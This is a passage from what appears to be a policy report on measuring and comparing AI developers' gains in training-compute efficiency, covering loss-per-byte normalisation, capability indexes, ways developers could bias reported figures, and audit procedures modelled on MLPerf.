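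Moving to larger runs can make efficiency appear to improve even when the algorithms have not. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers if the advantage over those is assumed to be a constant factor of 2. The same could happen in a company's reports. Suppose the steeper recipe dates from 2027 and the company invents nothing in 2028, but raises the size of its reference run from 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. Its gain over the 2026 recipe rises from 3.0 to 4.8. The company therefore has to compare each year's recipe with the previous year's at the same size, which here gives a gain of 1, meaning no improvement. It also has to keep at least two of the old sizes whenever it adds a new one. It can report the change from 3.0 to 4.8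 on a separate line to show the benefit of scale.

The developer should state the number of parameters and training tokens for each size of reference run. Companies often train on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Patel and Han mention ratios up to 100 times higher at the frontier. If a company's products use 400 tokens per parameter, the optimizer or data filter that works best in runs at 20 may not work best at 400, so at least one reference run should use the products' ratio.

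Nobody has published a curve that would give a slope for benchmark targets that include reinforcement learning. Forethought thinks the gains probably grow with size, because a model must succeed at a task some of the time before training can reinforce its successes, and a small model may never succeed. If a developer's smallest models can't reach the benchmark target with any amount of compute, the developer should report the smallest size at which its recipe can, and start the series of gains there.

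## Whether two developers' figures can be compared

A developer's measured gain can show whether it is improving even if it uses a private target, an old recipe of its own and its own counting rules. Comparing that gain with another developer's requires more information, and how much more depends on whether the reader wants to know which developer is improving faster or which one is ahead.

### Improvement, speed and level

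Suppose developers A and B train to the same target and count compute in the same way.

| Developer | Compute last year (FLOP) | Compute this year (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²² | 2 × 10²¹ | 5 |
| B | 2 × 10²¹ | 10²¹ | 2 |

A improved more, but B still needs half as much compute as A. In fact, A has only now reached the efficiency that B had a year ago. If the two companies published nothing but their gains, many readers would take A for the more efficient developer. The gains and the levels are related by

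C_A,new / C_B,new = (C_A,old / C_B,old) × (gain_B / gain_A),

which in the example is 5 × 2/5 = 2. The gains determine how the ratio between the two developers changes, but somebody has to measure the ratio itself at least once. If both kept up their pace, A would overtake B in about nine months. A may find its next factor of 5 harder, though, because part of this year's gain may have come from adopting methods that B already used.

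| Claim | Data needed |
|---|---|
| A developer has improved | Its compute at two dates, for the same target and with the same counting rules |
| One developer has improved faster than another | Both gains over the same period, for the same kind of target and at similar sizes of run |
| One developer is more efficient than another | Both developers' compute at the same date, for the same target and with the same counting rules |

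A constant error cancels out of the first claim, so if A always overcounts its compute by 20 percent, its gain is still 5. The error also cancels out of the second claim, but differences in the training stages or time periods that the gains cover do not. A gain that includes reinforcement learning measures something different from a gain in pretraining alone, and a gain of 5 over 18 months is only 2.9 a year. Nothing cancels out of the third claim, so a 20 percent overcount makes A look 20 percent more wasteful relative to B than it is.

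### Loss per token and loss per byte

Two developers can use the same loss target but require different levels of predictive performance, because their tokenizers split text differently. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1/16. If the word is a single token, the loss on that token is ln 16, or 2.77. If another tokenizer splits the word in two and the model gives each half a probability of 1/4, the word still has a probability of 1/16, but the average loss per token is 1.39 because the same total loss is spread over two tokens.

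Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text removes this effect, since the number of bytes does not depend on the tokenizer:

loss per byte = loss per token × number of tokens / number of bytes.

| Model | Loss per token | Bytes per token | Loss per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 4.5 | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.66 | 3.0 | 0.22 |

The second model's loss is much lower per token but higher per byte. (Researchers often divide the loss per byte by ln 2 to express it in bits, which gives 0.29 and 0.32 here.) A finer tokenizer also makes a model process more tokens for the same text, but a FLOP count already includes that extra computation.

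The forum post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) made this objection to Pachocki's proposal on the day he published it. It pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Anthropic's models therefore have a lower loss per token, and a naive comparison would put them much closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam quickly answered that OpenAI was not making a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was not hard. Davidmanheim replied that a good-faith effort to reach a common rule should not leave it to others to explain why the rule needs adjusting. The three are right that the adjustment is easy, at least for two models tested on the same text, and an efficiency report can avoid the dispute by giving loss per byte from the start.

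The same problem can arise within one company. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 3 percent fewer tokens, the loss per token would rise by about 3 percent. At GPT-4o's level that is 0.027, nearly the whole difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

The error can be even larger in a compute figure. In the worked example of a scaling ladder, the target loss is 2.50 and a doubling of compute lowers the loss by 0.07, so an uncorrected 3 percent error in the loss changes the estimated compute by a factor of about 2.

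### Private texts and different training data

Converting losses to a per-byte figure helps little if the developers test on different texts. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, so only the slopes of the two curves can be compared, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, notes. A difference in units alone could explain why GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is more than three times that of Claude Fable 5.2. If OpenAI's tokens averaged 3.2 bytes and Anthropic had reported its loss per byte, the two models would have the same loss per byte.

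Even slopes need to be compared with care, because the absolute fall in loss depends on the units. Between mid-2024 and November 2026, the loss of OpenAI's released models fell by 0.143, from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's fell by 0.042, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2. The percentage falls, which don't depend on the units, are almost equal at 15.8% and 15.1%.

The two companies may have progressed at different rates even though their losses fell by the same percentage. Some of the loss on any text is irreducible, and the share differs between texts. If OpenAI's irreducible loss were 0.4, the rest of its loss would have fallen by 28 percent rather than 15.8. Both curves also include the effect of any growth in compute, so equal percentages could reflect quite different gains in efficiency.

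Testing on a company's own code is also likely to favour its own models. If those models train on the rest of the codebase, they learn function names and style conventions that recur in the held-out part, and a rival's model does not. Testing both companies' models on OpenAI's code would put the results on the same scale, but the comparison would still be unfair.

A neutral text removes that advantage, but the developers' training data will still differ. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that the pretraining data determines how a model's losses on different texts relate to each other. Two models with the same loss on web pages can therefore have different losses on code. Suppose developer A needs 10²¹ FLOP to reach a target loss on code and B needs 2 × 10²¹, while the figures are reversed for a target on web pages. In a geometric mean with equal weights, the two developers are tied, and if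 code counts double, A is ahead by a factor of 1.26. Which of them is more efficient depends on how much weight code deserves, and more careful measurement would not settle that. The developers, or whoever compares them, should agree on the weights before anyone sees the results.

### A common scale for finished models

Outsiders can avoid the problem of private texts by comparing finished models on public benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 of 2.09 and GPT-5 of 2.65.

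To get from capability to efficiency, Ho and colleagues assume that

C = k · ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability and F its training compute in FLOP. Here k is the amount by which capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the recipe. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within a family share a recipe and differ in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. When they followed the models with the highest b instead, the central estimate was about 9.

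The equation can also compare two developers' levels:

A's compute need / B's compute need = (F_A / F_B) / exp((C_A − C_B) / k).

Suppose developer A's best model has a capability of 2.3 and took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and developer B's has a capability of 2.2 and took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With k = 0.168, A needs 1.4 times as much compute as B to reach the same capability, even though A's best model is more capable.

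The result is sensitive to k. The LLaMA 3.1 family gives a k of 0.12, with which A needs only 1.1 times as much as B, and LLaMA 2 gives 0.20, with which A needs 1.5 times as much. The choice of family affects the annual rate of improvement far more, with LLaMA 2 implying 4× a year and LLaMA 3.1 implying 20×. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to exclude it, and their full range runs from 1× to 50× a year. All three families are Meta's, so the method also assumes that other developers' models improve with compute as Meta's do. It also assumes that recipes improve equally at every size of run, which Ho and colleagues did not have the data to test.

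When developers' levels of efficiency are compared, any error in the compute estimates carries over in full. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many of them much less. Outsiders had assumed far more, as Faisal reports. An outsider who estimated a model's compute at three times the true amount would have judged its training recipe to be a third as efficient as it was. Errors of that size are too large for comparing the leading developers, because the ten best models in late 2025 lay within about 0.2 units of each other, which is equivalent to a factor of 3.3 in compute.

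#### Specialties

A single scale also leaves out what each developer is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. They call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. They also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, which found that two factors explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. One is general capability. Burnham named the other "Claudiness", meaning strength in coding combined with weakness in vision and mathematics.

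At k = 0.168, a specialty that adds 0.1 units to a developer's score on one test is equivalent to 1.8 times the compute. A developer that may pick its own benchmark target can gain that much over a rival through the choice alone.

The tests in an index matter for the same reason. According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference note about the organisation, Anthropic's internal version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few scores link the private tests to the public ones, so the internal scores can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's. A rival could not reproduce a target on the internal index, and even if it could, it would be competing on tests Anthropic had chosen.

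### Baselines and the catch-up dispute

Even with a shared target, two developers' gains are comparable only if their baselines are comparable. In the example, A's gain of 5 is relative to its own recipe from last year, which needed five times as much compute as B's recipe from that year. A's gain would be 1 if measured against B's old recipe, and B's gain would be 10 if measured against A's.

A dispute over MIRI's high estimate of algorithmic progress depended on this point. The estimate measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a given level of capability falls once some model has reached that level. The analysis takes a series of levels on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and tracks the least compute with which any model had yet reached each one. The rates at individual levels range from about 2× to about 30,000× a year.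 Their median is 16×, and their mean, using weights the author chose by judgement, is close to 60×.

A critic objected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 drove the result. Many people believe that the developers of these models used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, later developers could easily match the models with far less. The critic suggested estimating catch-up to models like these separately from catch-up to GPT, Claude or Gemini.

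The author reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted mean fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted that the original objection was wrong, but still thought this was a large change for leaving out two models, and considered the method unreliable because its results varied so widely with choices that should not matter. The critic also suspected that the estimate was too high, because later models may have been trained more specifically for benchmarks, or on data that included the questions, and because reasoning models move some of the compute from training to answering.

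The critic and the author ended up with fairly close estimates. The critic predicted that the least compute needed to score 65 would fall by a factor of nearly 13 in a year, from 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in September 2025 to about 3 × 10²³, but expected this to overstate true catch-up progress. The author expected 20× overall, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×.

The rerun shows that a couple of inefficient models don't explain the high estimate, at least when measured by the median. But the critic's point about baselines still applies to any single comparison. Suppose a developer's recipe reaches a target with 10²¹ FLOP today, and all three possible baselines are a year old.

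| Baseline | Compute needed (FLOP) | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own recipe | 3 × 10²¹ | 3 |
| A good public recipe | 8 × 10²¹ | 8 |
| The first model to reach the target, trained wastefully | 4 × 10²² | 40 |

All three gains are arithmetically correct, but only the first measures what the developer achieved in that year. The last is 13 times as large because its baseline is another developer's inefficient model. Catch-up estimates often have such baselines, since the first developer to reach a new level tends to care more about reaching it than about saving compute. Later developers may also train on the outputs of better models, which the first did not have. A catch-up rate is useful for judging how soon others will have enough compute to reach a given capability. A developer is not necessarily slow if its gain over its own previous recipe is smaller than the catch-up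 rate.

### Ways to make the figures comparable

#### A public baseline that everyone runs

Developers could all measure their recipes against the same reference recipe, with published code, data and settings. If that recipe needs 1.6 × 10²² FLOP to reach the target in the example, A reports a gain of 8 this year and B a gain of 16. Readers can then tell from the ratio of the two gains alone that B needs half as much compute as A.

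Mistakes in the baseline matter least when both developers use the same public recipe. If that recipe is badly tuned and would need only half as much compute when tuned well, both gains are twice as large as they should be, but the ratio between them is unchanged. A shared baseline also helps show whether developers count compute the same way. Everyone who trains the public recipe with the same settings should count the same number of FLOP, so if one developer counts 30 percent more than another, their counting rules differ.

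A public baseline can also partly correct for differences between developers' private texts. If A's text is harder to predict than B's, the public recipe will also need more compute to reach a given loss on A's text, so much of the difference in difficulty cancels out. The baseline doesn't correct for the advantage a developer gets from having trained on similar text, because the public recipe lacks that advantage.

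The main drawback is the amount of compute the baseline run takes. A developer with a gain of 16 needs 16 times as much for the baseline run as for its own. If developers use a shared public text, one organisation can do the baseline run and publish the result for everyone, but with private texts each developer has to do its own. The gap between the public recipe and developers' own recipes also widens every year, so someone has to replace the public recipe regularly and train the old and new versions to the same target to link them. Patel and Han's yearly pairs of open recipes and public datasets could serve as a template, although their runs were far smaller than a frontier company would need.

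#### A test set that a third party holds

Ivanov's comparison of open-weight models is one example of a shared test. It used the same recent texts for every model and corrected for differences between tokenizers. For open models, this requires no cooperation from the developers. Repeating the test exactly is harder, because copyright prevents Ivanov from publishing the texts, and running the collection scripts again may produce slightly different ones. A series of measurements meant to last for years therefore needs an organisation to keep an exact copy of the texts.

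Closed models present a further problem, because either the organisation has to send its secret text to the developer or the developer has to send its secret model to the organisation. Evaluators who work inside the company could run the test there. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, partly so that they can monitor key metrics. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI has made a similar commitment. If the same organisation worked in both companies, it could use the same text and the same program to calculate loss per byte.

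Recent web pages will probably be in next year's training sets, so the organisation would have to commission text that nobody publishes or, for every report, link a new text to the old one. A shared text makes the losses comparable, but the evaluators would still need access to the training records to compare how the developers counted compute.

#### Figures indexed to a developer's own past

A developer could set its first compute figure to 100 and report later ones relative to that. A's index would then fall from 100 to 20, and B's from 100 to 50. The companies wouldn't need to agree on anything or reveal which of them is ahead. But because the indexes leave out the absolute figures, they can't be used to compare how much compute each developer needs, and a chart with both lines would make A look more efficient than B whether or not it was.

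Mowshowitz, who wants every frontier company to publish its loss figures, considers this acceptable as a start, because the change in loss between models of the same family matters most at first. That seems right if the aim is to learn whether progress is speeding up. If B's index halves one year and falls by three quarters the next, B's progress has accelerated, whatever A's figures are.

One shared measurement would make indexed figures much more useful. If a third party had found last year that A needed 5 times as much compute as B to reach a shared target, readers could calculate this year's ratio as 5 × 20/50 = 2 without a new comparison. This assumes that each developer's gain on its own target is about the same as its gain on the shared one, so the third party should repeat the measurement every few years.

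#### Industry aggregates

The choice of average makes a surprising difference to the industry-wide figure that Chan and colleagues suggested. The following results all come from A's and B's figures.

| Aggregate | Gain |
|---|---|
| Fall in the lowest compute that any developer needs | 2 |
| Geometric mean of the gains | 3.2 |
| Arithmetic mean of the gains | 3.5 |
| Fall in the developers' total compute | 4 |

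The total depends mostly on the least efficient developer, so it falls fast when that developer catches up. The arithmetic mean also gives extra weight to large gains. The geometric mean suits a quantity that multiplies from year to year, but it still doesn't separate catching up from new progress. The first row is the relevant one for measuring how fast the best methods are improving, and it requires all the developers to train to a common target.

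If only two companies report, each can work out the other's gain from the average, since it knows its own. With three or four, a company can still work out the average of its rivals' gains. A newcomer with an inefficient recipe would also raise the total compute, even if every existing participant had improved. The organisation that collects the figures should therefore calculate each year's change only from companies that reported in both years, and publish the fall in the lowest compute alongside the geometric mean.

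## How a developer could bias the figure, and how to check it

A shared target makes two developers' figures comparable only if both report honestly, and a company can have reasons to overstate or understate its gain. Investors and job applicants will read a large gain as a sign that the company gets more out of its chips than its rivals. A small gain suits a company that is close to a safety threshold, or that leads the field and does not want competitors to know by how much. The motive to understate has probably grown since companies and researchers began to discuss limits on AI development in late 2026. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks that gains in compute efficiency, rather than growth in compute, account for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. A company that reported a tenfold gain would give regulators an argument for slowing it down.

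Casper and colleagues worry mainly about undercounting, because a developer that leaves out part of its compute can stay below a legal threshold. In an efficiency report, the same omission raises the reported gain. Lenient counting rules could therefore lead a company to understate its compute and overstate its efficiency.

A false figure also affects the next report. In this example, the developer overstates the compute of its 2027 run by half.

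| | Compute in 2026 (FLOP) | Compute in 2027 (FLOP) | Compute in 2028 (FLOP) | Gain to 2027 | Gain to 2028 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 10²¹ | 4 × 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 2.5 | 4 | 10 |
| Reported | 10²¹ | 6 × 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 1.7 | 6 | 10 |

The total is right, but progress seems to speed up much more than it did. Inflating every year's gain is harder because the errors compound. A developer whose true gain is 4x a year but who always reports 5x has to understate its compute by 20 percent in the first year and by almost half in the third. Long-run totals are therefore more trustworthy than apparent changes of pace, as long as somebody checks the latest figure.

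### Ways to inflate the gain

In the worked example of a scaling ladder, the baseline recipe needs 10²¹ FLOP to reach a loss of 2.50 and the current recipe needs 2.44 × 10²⁰, so the gain is 4.1. Near the target, each doubling of compute lowers the loss by only 0.07, so small distortions of the loss have a large effect on the calculated gain.

#### Training data that resemble the test

A developer that knows the held-out text can add similar text to its training data, or even copies of the test itself. This need not be deliberate, since a filter that favours good web pages may also favour the pages from which the test came. An auditor can detect it by testing the old and new models on fresh text of the same kind and calculating

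excess = (L_fresh − L_test)_new − (L_fresh − L_test)_old.

Suppose both models have a loss of 2.50 on the original test. On the fresh text, the old model has a loss of 2.52 and the new one 2.55. The old model's result suggests that the fresh text is harder by 0.02, which leaves 0.03 of the new model's increase unexplained. That 0.03 is equivalent to a factor of 2^(0.03/0.07), or 1.35, in compute, so the corrected gain is about 3.0.

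The auditor can also search the training data for long strings of words from the test, though this will miss paraphrases. The best rule is to reveal the text only after the developer has finalized its training data. Outsiders who have no fresh text can only speculate. When OpenAI published its loss curve, the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but thought it possible because the held-out set is so small.

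#### A recipe tuned only for the reference run

A developer can bias the figure by tuning the learning rate, batch size and model shape for exactly the size of the reference run, even if it never uses those settings again. Suppose it tunes the run of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP this way and lowers the loss from 2.52 to 2.50. The run now reaches the target by itself, and the gain rises from 4.1 to 5.0. However, the tuned run stands out because its loss is about 0.02 below a line through the other three runs of the ladder. In the original ladder, all four losses were within 0.004 of a straight line.

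A more careful developer would tune every run on the ladder, and the auditor would have to compare the settings with those of a production run. To prevent the same problem, AlgoPerf requires that the range of settings entrants submit under its external tuning rules not be specific to any one task (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating Neural Network Training*). The equivalent for a reference run would be a formula that gives the settings for any amount of compute. The developer would submit it before learning which sizes the auditor would test.

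#### Uncounted teachers and tuning runs

In the worked example, leaving out the compute that a teacher model used to write training text raised the gain from 2.9 to 4.1. The developer's records will still contain evidence of that compute, because a large model must have run for some time to write the text and somebody must have saved the output. The developer should give the origin of every dataset in the run, and the auditor should look for matching entries in the compute logs. Tuning runs leave similar entries, which the auditor can compare with the tuning budget the developer fixed in advance.

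A developer could also bias the figure by having another company generate the data. Casper and colleagues define a developer broadly enough to include several legal entities in a formal partnership, so that partners cannot divide a project to avoid a threshold. They also recommend separate thresholds for compute and cost, because machine-written data take a lot of compute but little money, while human-written data are expensive and take no compute. An efficiency report could likewise state the cost of the data next to the FLOP count. If the gain doubled in a year when the company bought a lot of expert writing, readers would then know that the purchase might explain it.

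#### A weak baseline

The easiest way to exaggerate the gain is to tune the baseline poorly, since nobody at the company has much reason to improve an old recipe. If poor tuning doubled the compute the old recipe needed, the reported gain would double to 8.2. Wen and colleagues found that a widely copied AdamW setting caused an error of this size, so it can easily happen by accident.

In a regular series of reports, this year's baseline should match last year's result, and a developer that reports a higher compute figure for the same recipe has to explain the difference. The first report has no earlier result to compare with, so the auditor should retune the baseline with the same tuning budget as the new recipe. If the baseline recipe is public, the auditor can also compare the developer's figure with the results of other people who have tuned it.

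#### The best of many seeds

Suppose the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01. A developer that trains with 20 seeds and reports only the best will report a loss about 0.019 below the average. If it does this for the runs on both sides of the target, the reported gain rises from 4.1 to 4.9. With 100 seeds it would be 5.3, so a longer search adds little. Training both runs 20 times takes 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.012 percent of a production run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

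If a developer reports only the best of several runs, the others should appear in the compute logs, and the result will usually get worse when somebody repeats the run with new seeds. The simplest safeguard is for the auditor to choose the seeds. MLPerf, a family of benchmarks from the consortium MLCommons, has a similar rule for its tests of finished models. Under a 2024 version of its submission rules, the working group's chair distributes the random seeds a week before the deadline.

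### Ways to deflate the gain

Making a new recipe look worse takes less skill than making it look better. The developer can tune the old recipe unusually well, count doubtful items of compute only for the new one, or leave something out.

The most direct way to understate the gain is to leave the newest ideas out of the "current recipe". If the company's latest optimizer makes training 1.5 times as efficient and the reference run uses the previous one, the reported gain falls from 4.1 to 2.7. An auditor can check for this by comparing the reference run's code with the production code, which will contain the newer optimizer. An auditor can also extend the declared recipe's scaling curve to the size of the latest production run. Suppose the curve predicts a loss of 1.80, but the production model has a loss of 1.74 on the same text. If doubling compute lowers the loss by 0.04 at that size, the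 declared recipe would need about 2.8 times as much compute to match the production model.

This result could also come from a gain that grows with scale, so it would not prove that the developer had hidden anything. Davidson gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A company that wanted to look slow could use such a design openly and keep its reference run small. To tell the two explanations apart, the auditor can train the production recipe at the size of the reference run. If it does no better there than the declared recipe, the difference comes from scale. Tying the reference run's size to that of production runs, or letting the auditor choose the size at random, would limit this bias.

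Late adoption is harder to police. A company might confirm in March that a method works, make its reference run in June and add the method to its standard recipe in July. Every statement in the June report would be true. The dates of experiments and code changes could reveal the delay, and over several years the large gains would tend to come just after reporting dates. Not announcing the date of the reference run in advance would help. The rules could also count every method that had passed the company's own tests by a given day as part of the current recipe, even if no production model used it yet.

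A limit on AI development would strengthen the motive to hold methods back. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that companies under a limit on loss would still have an incentive to look for better algorithms. They would build up a stock of unused methods, which could leak to others or allow a sudden jump if a company broke the limit. A reference run that included those methods would show how large the stock was, so a company building one up would have good reason to leave them out.

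### Kaplan's objection to loss

In his reply to OpenAI's proposal for limits based on loss, Kaplan objected, among other things, that developers could manipulate the figure. According to oaoage's summary, a developer can change the figure by altering its training setup or the format of the test, without changing what the finished model can do.

Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example in which a very capable model assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. The model could manage without the letter, but its loss on any text containing a Z would be infinite, because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. It would therefore meet any requirement that loss stay above a set level. They expect auditors to notice a trick this obvious but think subtler versions probably exist. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further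 to see whether its loss quickly falls. Larsen and colleagues add that some training data might worsen the loss in a way that further training could not easily undo.

All of this helps a company that wants to report a small gain, because a recipe that predicts the test text badly needs more compute to reach the target. It is much less useful for reporting a large gain, because a model can only lower its loss on unseen text by predicting that text better, and leaving out a letter doesn't help it do that.

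Test format matters less for an efficiency figure than for a limit. Suppose a new way of splitting documents raises every model's loss by 0.03. Under a fixed limit, a company could switch to the new format and then train a stronger model. In a reference run, both the old and new recipes would need more compute to reach a loss of 2.50, and if their curves are parallel, the ratio would stay the same. The format would then distort the gain only if the developer changed it for just one recipe, which would turn a gain of 4.1 into 3.0 or 5.5. Freezing the test program prevents this.

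The objection about training data applies here almost in full. A developer can raise its gain on a test made of code by training on more code. This is real progress towards the target under the definition of a compute-equivalent gain, but readers can judge how narrow it is only if the developer also reports the loss on other kinds of text, preferably with a benchmark score.

In one respect, a reference run is easier to manipulate than a limit. A limit applies to models that the company wants to sell, so a trick that weakens a model costs the company money. Nobody will use the reference model, so the developer can train it on text similar to the test or leave out its best methods without harming any product. An audit therefore has to compare the reference run with production training.

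### The precedent of MLPerf Training

Chip makers and cloud companies have faced a similar problem for years, because they want to advertise how fast their machines train models but do not trust each other's figures. The MLPerf Training benchmark measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a fixed quality target. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that in version 6.0, from 2026, Microsoft trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to its target in 7.07 minutes on 8,192 chips. That is about 965 chip-hours. The result does not measure Microsoft's own training recipes, because the benchmark mainly compares hardware and software speed.

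#### Closed and open divisions

MLPerf uses two divisions to separate speed from changes in method. In the closed division, entrants must train the reference model. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* explains that this allows an "apples-to-apples" comparison of hardware platforms or software frameworks. Entrants in the open division may use a different model and can name it next to the result.

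The closed rules allow little tuning. AMD reports that in one language-model benchmark of version 5.1, entrants could change only the batch size, the learning rate and the number of warm-up samples, over which the learning rate rises to its full value. Each evaluation used the same 1,024 sequences of text, about 8.4 million tokens in total, in the same order.

MLPerf's most useful check applies mainly to the baseline. Repeating the baseline is like a closed-division entry, because the recipe is fixed and only the hardware and software may differ. In a reference run, the developer is supposed to change the recipe, which makes it more like an open-division entry.

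#### Reference convergence points

The check uses reference convergence points, which record how many epochs the reference program needs to reach the target with given settings. They were part of MLPerf's standard method by 2021. Dell Technologies explains that a program compares each entry with these points to catch entries that reach the target in fewer epochs than the reference. Faster chips shorten each epoch but should not reduce the number of epochs. If an entry needs far fewer, its submitter has probably changed the method or picked lucky runs.

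Suppose that, over ten runs each, the reference needs an average of 10.0 epochs and an entry needs 9.3. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/10), or about 0.22 epochs. The entry is too fast by more than three standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance.

The number of required runs depends on the benchmark. Dell Technologies lists 40 for medical image segmentation in version 3.0, 10 for speech recognition and 3 for the large language model. MLCommons discards the fastest and slowest results and averages the rest, so with three runs only the middle result counts. It estimates that the average still varies by very roughly 2.5 percent either way for image benchmarks and 5 percent for the others.

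MLPerf has also corrected results with this method. According to the same MLCommons page, training results that took fewer epochs than the reference with the same settings "were normalized to the expected number of epochs". If an entry took 20 minutes and 9 epochs where the reference needed 10, the corrected time would be 22.2 minutes. This would remove only the gain from unexplained faster learning, so the entrant would still get credit for a fast machine.

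If last year's recipe suddenly reaches the target with fewer tokens, a developer could apply the same correction to its baseline. The current recipe can't have a similar lower bound on tokens, because the purpose of improving it is to learn with fewer of them.

#### Review by competitors

MLPerf relies on rivals to find what the program misses. Every entrant must review at least one other entry, and all entrants can see all code and results before publication. They have a week to file objections, and each objection must cite the offending lines and the rule they break. The review committee includes a representative of each entrant. It tries to reach "grudging consensus" and votes if it can't. Members may vote on their own entries, which the rules justify as a balance of interests because competitors are on the committee too. If an objection is upheld, the entrant must fix its code, move to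 the open division or withdraw.

The review also covers tuning. Entrants may borrow each other's settings during the review if they declare it, so an entrant that found good settings with a large search loses part of its advantage. Two developers with the same public baseline could use this rule to agree on the baseline's best settings.

The rules also set a minimum size for disputes. The committee may waive a correction that changes performance by less than 2 percent in total and does not affect the ranking. After publication, a challenge must concern a breach that made the result look better, where fixing it would worsen the result by more than 5 percent. An investigator without a conflict of interest writes a short confidential report. A reference run needs higher thresholds, because measurement error alone gave the gain in the worked example a standard error of 7 percent.

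The public can learn little about individual disputes, because deliberations and votes are confidential and MLPerf deletes the private repository with the objections once the next round's entries are public. That may be why the best-documented correction is a general note about normalized results that doesn't name a company. The published results are easier to check, because MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results* links each one to its code. AMD also published instructions and ready-made software for repeating its version 6.0 runs.

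Another MLPerf rule suits reference runs particularly well. A company may enter a system that customers cannot buy yet, but must enter it again once it is available, usually in the next round. If the company doesn't, or if the system performs worse the second time, MLPerf marks the earlier result as invalid. A developer could use a new method in its reference run before any production model has it, but would have to mark the earlier gain as unconfirmed if no production run has used the method by the next report.

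AI developers are unlikely to let competitors read their training recipes the way MLPerf entrants do, so an outside auditor has to review them instead. Faisal reports that Kaplan wants embedded auditors. They would have access to the recipes but lack a competitor's motive to find faults, so the audit has to rely more on unannounced and repeated checks.

### An audit procedure

The audit begins on a date the developer does not know in advance. Within a few days, the developer hands over its code, its list of training data, its counting rules and its formula for choosing settings at any size. If the material is too sensitive to leave its premises, the developer can give the auditor a cryptographic hash of each file instead. A hash is a short string calculated from the file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

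The auditor reveals the new test text and draws the sizes only after this. The auditor could also draw loss targets instead of sizes, since each target implies an amount of compute. For example, the auditor might pick three targets at random from the range that the current recipe reaches with between 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP. The developer can then no longer tune a single run by hand, and any advantage it has on the original text will show up as a worse result on the new text. The original text remains useful for continuing the series.

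Next, the developer lists every difference between the reference recipe and the recipe for its latest production model, and gives a reason for each. Some differences are harmless, such as a different way of dividing the model between chips. For the others, the auditor requests or runs an ablation. The auditor then checks whether the scaling curve predicts the production model's loss, and reads the records of recent experiments to find methods that worked but are missing from both recipes.

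#### What compute logs can verify

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies keep a database of all the compute they use, with the chip-hours of every workload. The paper's sample entries also list the type of work, user, chip, model and data. An auditor of a reference run could search such a database for the teacher model's runs, tuning runs and runs with additional seeds.

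Large uses of compute are much easier to verify from the logs than small ones. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a typical speed for a recent chip, a run of 2.44 × 10²⁰ FLOP takes about 170 chip-hours. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is not robust enough against a company that is trying to cheat, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. For a company with 100,000 chips, 6 percent of one day's compute is 144,000 chip-hours, enough for about 850 runs of this size, so a developer could hide a whole search for lucky seeds within the error.

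Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says the basic weakness of nearly all restrictions on the inputs to AI research is unmonitored compute. A company can do the prohibited work on chips that nobody is effectively watching. For a reference run, the auditor can avoid this weakness by not relying on the developer's own runs for the official figure.

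#### The observed run

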